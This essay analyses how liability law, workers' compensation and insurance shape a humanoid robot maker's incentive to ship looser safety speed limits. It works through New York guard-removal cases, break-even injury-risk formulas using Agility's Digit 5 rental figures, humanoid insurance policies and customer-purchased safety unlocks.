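In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine because the injured worker's employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. A robot maker would cite this case if a warehouse had broken a software lock. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the same court held that a maker could be liable if it had deliberately built the truck to work without the guard. A humanoid with a speed menu looks more like the forklift than the moulding machine, because the maker supplies the menu.

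In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed while the shop owned it. The New York court held that a maker could have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even when the removal defeated a design defect claim. A jury initially assigned 5% of the responsibility to the maker and 95% to the shop. Other states treat foreseeable alterations differently, so a maker can't rely on New York's rules everywhere.

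A warehouse employee injured by a humanoid generally can't sue her employer. She gives up that right in exchange for workers' compensation, which pays for medical care and part of her lost wages regardless of who was at fault. She can still sue the robot's maker, the integrator and the AI supplier, and they may be the only companies she can sue for pain or for the rest of her lost wages.

This protection gives the employer less reason to keep the cap low. The warehouse benefits from faster work, while its insurer pays the injured worker a limited amount. The warehouse's premiums may rise and safety inspectors may fine it, but it generally avoids the larger award a jury might make. The protection doesn't apply to a delivery driver from another company, who could sue the warehouse as well as the maker.

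State law also affects how much of the award the maker pays. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to an employer that the worker can't sue, which may reduce the maker's share. Others let the worker collect more or all of the award from the maker. A maker that sells the same robot nationwide therefore faces different costs in different states for the same raised cap.

### When looser limits pay

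A maker has more reason to ship looser safety limits when it expects to bear less of the cost of injuries. Suppose looser limits earn the maker $2,000 more per robot each year, and a serious injury costs $5 million in compensation and legal expenses. If the maker bears the whole cost, looser limits are profitable as long as they add fewer than one serious injury per 2,500 robot-years. If it expects to bear only a fifth, the threshold rises to one per 500 robot-years.

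With g for the yearly gain per robot, C for the cost of an injury, s for the share the maker bears and H for its other losses from the accident, the break-even risk is:

p = g / (sC + H)

The other losses could be larger than the compensation. Sankar (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics* that Agility's $300 million in orders for Digit 5 comes from one three-year contract for 1,000 rented robots. If an accident stopped all of them for a month and the customer didn't pay for that month, Agility would lose $8.5 million in rent. The table applies that loss to the assumed gain of $2,000.

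| What the maker pays after an injury | Total | Looser limits pay if they add fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the injury cost | $1 million | 1 injury in 500 robot-years |
| The whole injury cost | $5 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| A fifth of the cost, plus the month's rent | $9.5 million | 1 in 4,750 |
| The whole cost, plus the month's rent | $13.5 million | 1 in 6,750 |

A fleet-wide halt costs more as a company grows, which gives the company more reason to be cautious. Agility projects in its filing that it will have about 7,000 Digit 5 robots in 2030, and losing a month's rent on that many would cost $59.5 million. A successful claim could also make later ones easier in Europe, where a court may find a robot defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

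Remote updates have the opposite effect. If Agility could fix the fault in a day by slowing every robot, the lost rent for 1,000 robots would be only about $280,000. The update wouldn't necessarily count against Agility in court. US federal courts generally don't admit a repair made after an accident as proof that the earlier design was defective, and under the Directive, a better later version isn't proof by itself.

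The $2,000 gain is small for a robot as expensive as Digit 5. It rents for $102,000 a year, so 10% more work would be worth about $10,200 a year if the rent rose to match. Leaving aside the risk of a halt, if Agility bore the full cost of injuries, looser limits would then be profitable as long as they added fewer than about one injury per 490 robot-years. If it bore a fifth of the cost, the threshold would be about one per 98 robot-years.

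Agility's planned contracts delay that gain, however. Sankar points out that customers pay the same fee whether Digit works one shift or three, so extra output earns Agility nothing until the customer decides whether to renew. He estimates that the robot costs about the same as human labour at roughly 330 operating hours a month. If safety stops took up a quarter of its time, it would need 440 hours to do the same work. A maker that rents out robots might therefore keep strict limits early in a contract and face the most pressure to loosen them as renewal approaches.

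No maker knows the added risk well enough to use these thresholds precisely, so an optimistic executive and a cautious engineer could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions. A maker would need about 7,500 robot-years without a serious injury to show from experience alone that a setting causes fewer than one in 2,500 robot-years. Digit's whole record is about 33 robot-years, at 2,000 hours a year.

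### What insurers cover

Insurance could turn the risk of an injury into a cost that the maker or customer notices every year. If looser limits added $2,000 to the annual premium, they would cancel the gain in the example. To price this difference, insurers would need to know the robot's settings and how they affect injuries.

Chinese insurers already sell policies specifically for humanoids. Hangzhou municipal government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes one from PICC that covers injuries to other people, as well as damage to the robot from falls, electrical failures, cyberattacks and abnormal operation. A university business incubator paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot to insure two 60 kg humanoids, according to Ground News' *Insurance policy for humanoid robots*. If looser safety limits produced a gain of $2,000 per robot, an insurer would have to charge nearly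 four times that premium for the looser robot to cancel the gain.

That premium is weak evidence about the risk of injury. If the insurer spent all of it on $5 million injury claims, it could pay one about every 7,000 robot-years. But such policies can also cover damage to the robot, and their limit on injury claims may be far below $5 million.

(Re)in Asia describes a policy in Ningbo that businesses can buy by the day, week or month, and that covers production, sale, leasing and use. Short policies suit firms that rent out robots for events, and could let an insurer change the price soon after a customer changes a limit. But an expert quoted by zhangxinyue (2025) said that most liability insurance for robots covers only physical injuries, whereas the EU Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm.

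Western insurers have to fit humanoids into several existing kinds of policy. Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI* lists general liability for injuries the robot causes, product liability for defects, cyber insurance for hacking and software failures, and workers' compensation for employees. Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* warns that one malfunction can involve several of these policies and leave losses that none of them covers. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, the lawyer Thomas Bentz questions whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber cover.

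Some insurers may exclude injuries caused by humanoids. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American body that writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI. AI exclusions are still relatively uncommon, according to Insurance Business. A humanoid's language-driven planner might count as generative AI, while a simple speed check in its safety-rated controller would not. After the warehouse accident, the insurer and its customer could argue about whether the planner or the controller caused the broken hip.

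PYMNTS reports that insurers have little claims history for autonomous robots, and that a robot's operating limits can change after they write a policy. Insurers could respond by requiring customers to report every change, or by refusing to pay if the settings no longer match those in the policy. Checksums from the safety controller would let them enforce such a condition at little expense. If insurers charge the same premium for every humanoid, insurance may weaken the reason for caution, because careful owners' premiums will cover part of the losses that careless owners cause.

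Agility's *Agility Opens New Fremont Facility to Accelerate Physical AI Development* (2026) includes a long list of business risks, among them AI regulation, cybersecurity incidents and legal proceedings, but doesn't separately mention injuries or product liability. This is weak evidence that Agility is unconcerned about them, since lawyers write such lists in general terms and this one refers investors to fuller risk factors in the company's filings.

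Agility has money to pay damages. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company began trading on Nasdaq in November after a merger that raised about $465 million before expenses. A $5 million award would be about 1% of that. The same award could bankrupt a small start-up, leaving the injured person with little unless the company was insured. A start-up close to running out of money may also worry less about a lawsuit that will take years to reach court.

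### Selling customers the key

A maker can combine strict and loose limits by shipping the robot with a low speed cap and letting customers unlock a higher one after they accept responsibility for injuries. If that reduces the maker's expected share of an injury's cost from all of it to a fifth, offering the unlock can be profitable even when making the higher speed the default would not be.

Suppose the higher cap adds one serious injury per 1,000 robot-years. At the same $5 million per injury, the expected harm is $5,000 per robot-year. A maker that bore all of that cost would not loosen the limit for a $2,000 gain, but one that bore a fifth would expect to pay $1,000 and could profit from selling the unlock. If the accident causes no wider halt, the two makers' incentives differ in this way for any added risk between one injury per 2,500 robot-years and one per 500.

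The warehouse would not necessarily bear all of the other $4,000. If it paid only $500,000 per injury through workers' compensation, it would expect to pay $500 per robot-year. The maker and the warehouse together would then face $1,500 in costs for a $2,000 gain, and the remaining $3,500 would fall on injured workers, their families and public services. Both companies could agree to the change even though it did more harm than good.

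An official unlock also makes a fleet-wide halt less likely. After an accident at a site that had raised the cap, the maker could tell other customers that their robots still had the factory settings. This would be less convincing if most customers had bought the unlock.

European law makes this strategy harder. Because the maker authorised the change, it would probably remain liable to the injured worker, and no contract with the warehouse can limit her claim. The maker could still ask its customer to promise reimbursement, which might be worth a lot from a large retailer but very little from a family that had clicked "accept" in an app. European makers therefore have a reason to offer the unlock only to business customers, although lower damages awards in many European countries reduce what they stand to lose.

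Letting customers unlock the robot's safety cap is more likely to save the maker money in the United States. In some states the maker can argue that the customer altered the product, and it can ask business customers to agree by contract to cover its losses. Such a contract, once signed, can often make an employer pay even where workers' compensation prevents the injured employee from suing the employer. The maker's best protection would be a lock that opened only after a new risk assessment. If anyone could remove the cap by pressing a button marked "performance mode", an injured worker's lawyers could argue strongly that the maker had designed the robot to be used without the cap.

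Courts have not yet settled most of this. Gruendel's suit against Figure is about his dismissal, so it won't decide who compensates an injured person. The new European rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and courts may take years to issue their first judgments on humanoids under them. Until then, makers will have to guess what share of an injury's cost they would pay, and a maker that expects to pay a fifth will accept five times as much added risk as one that expects to pay all of it.
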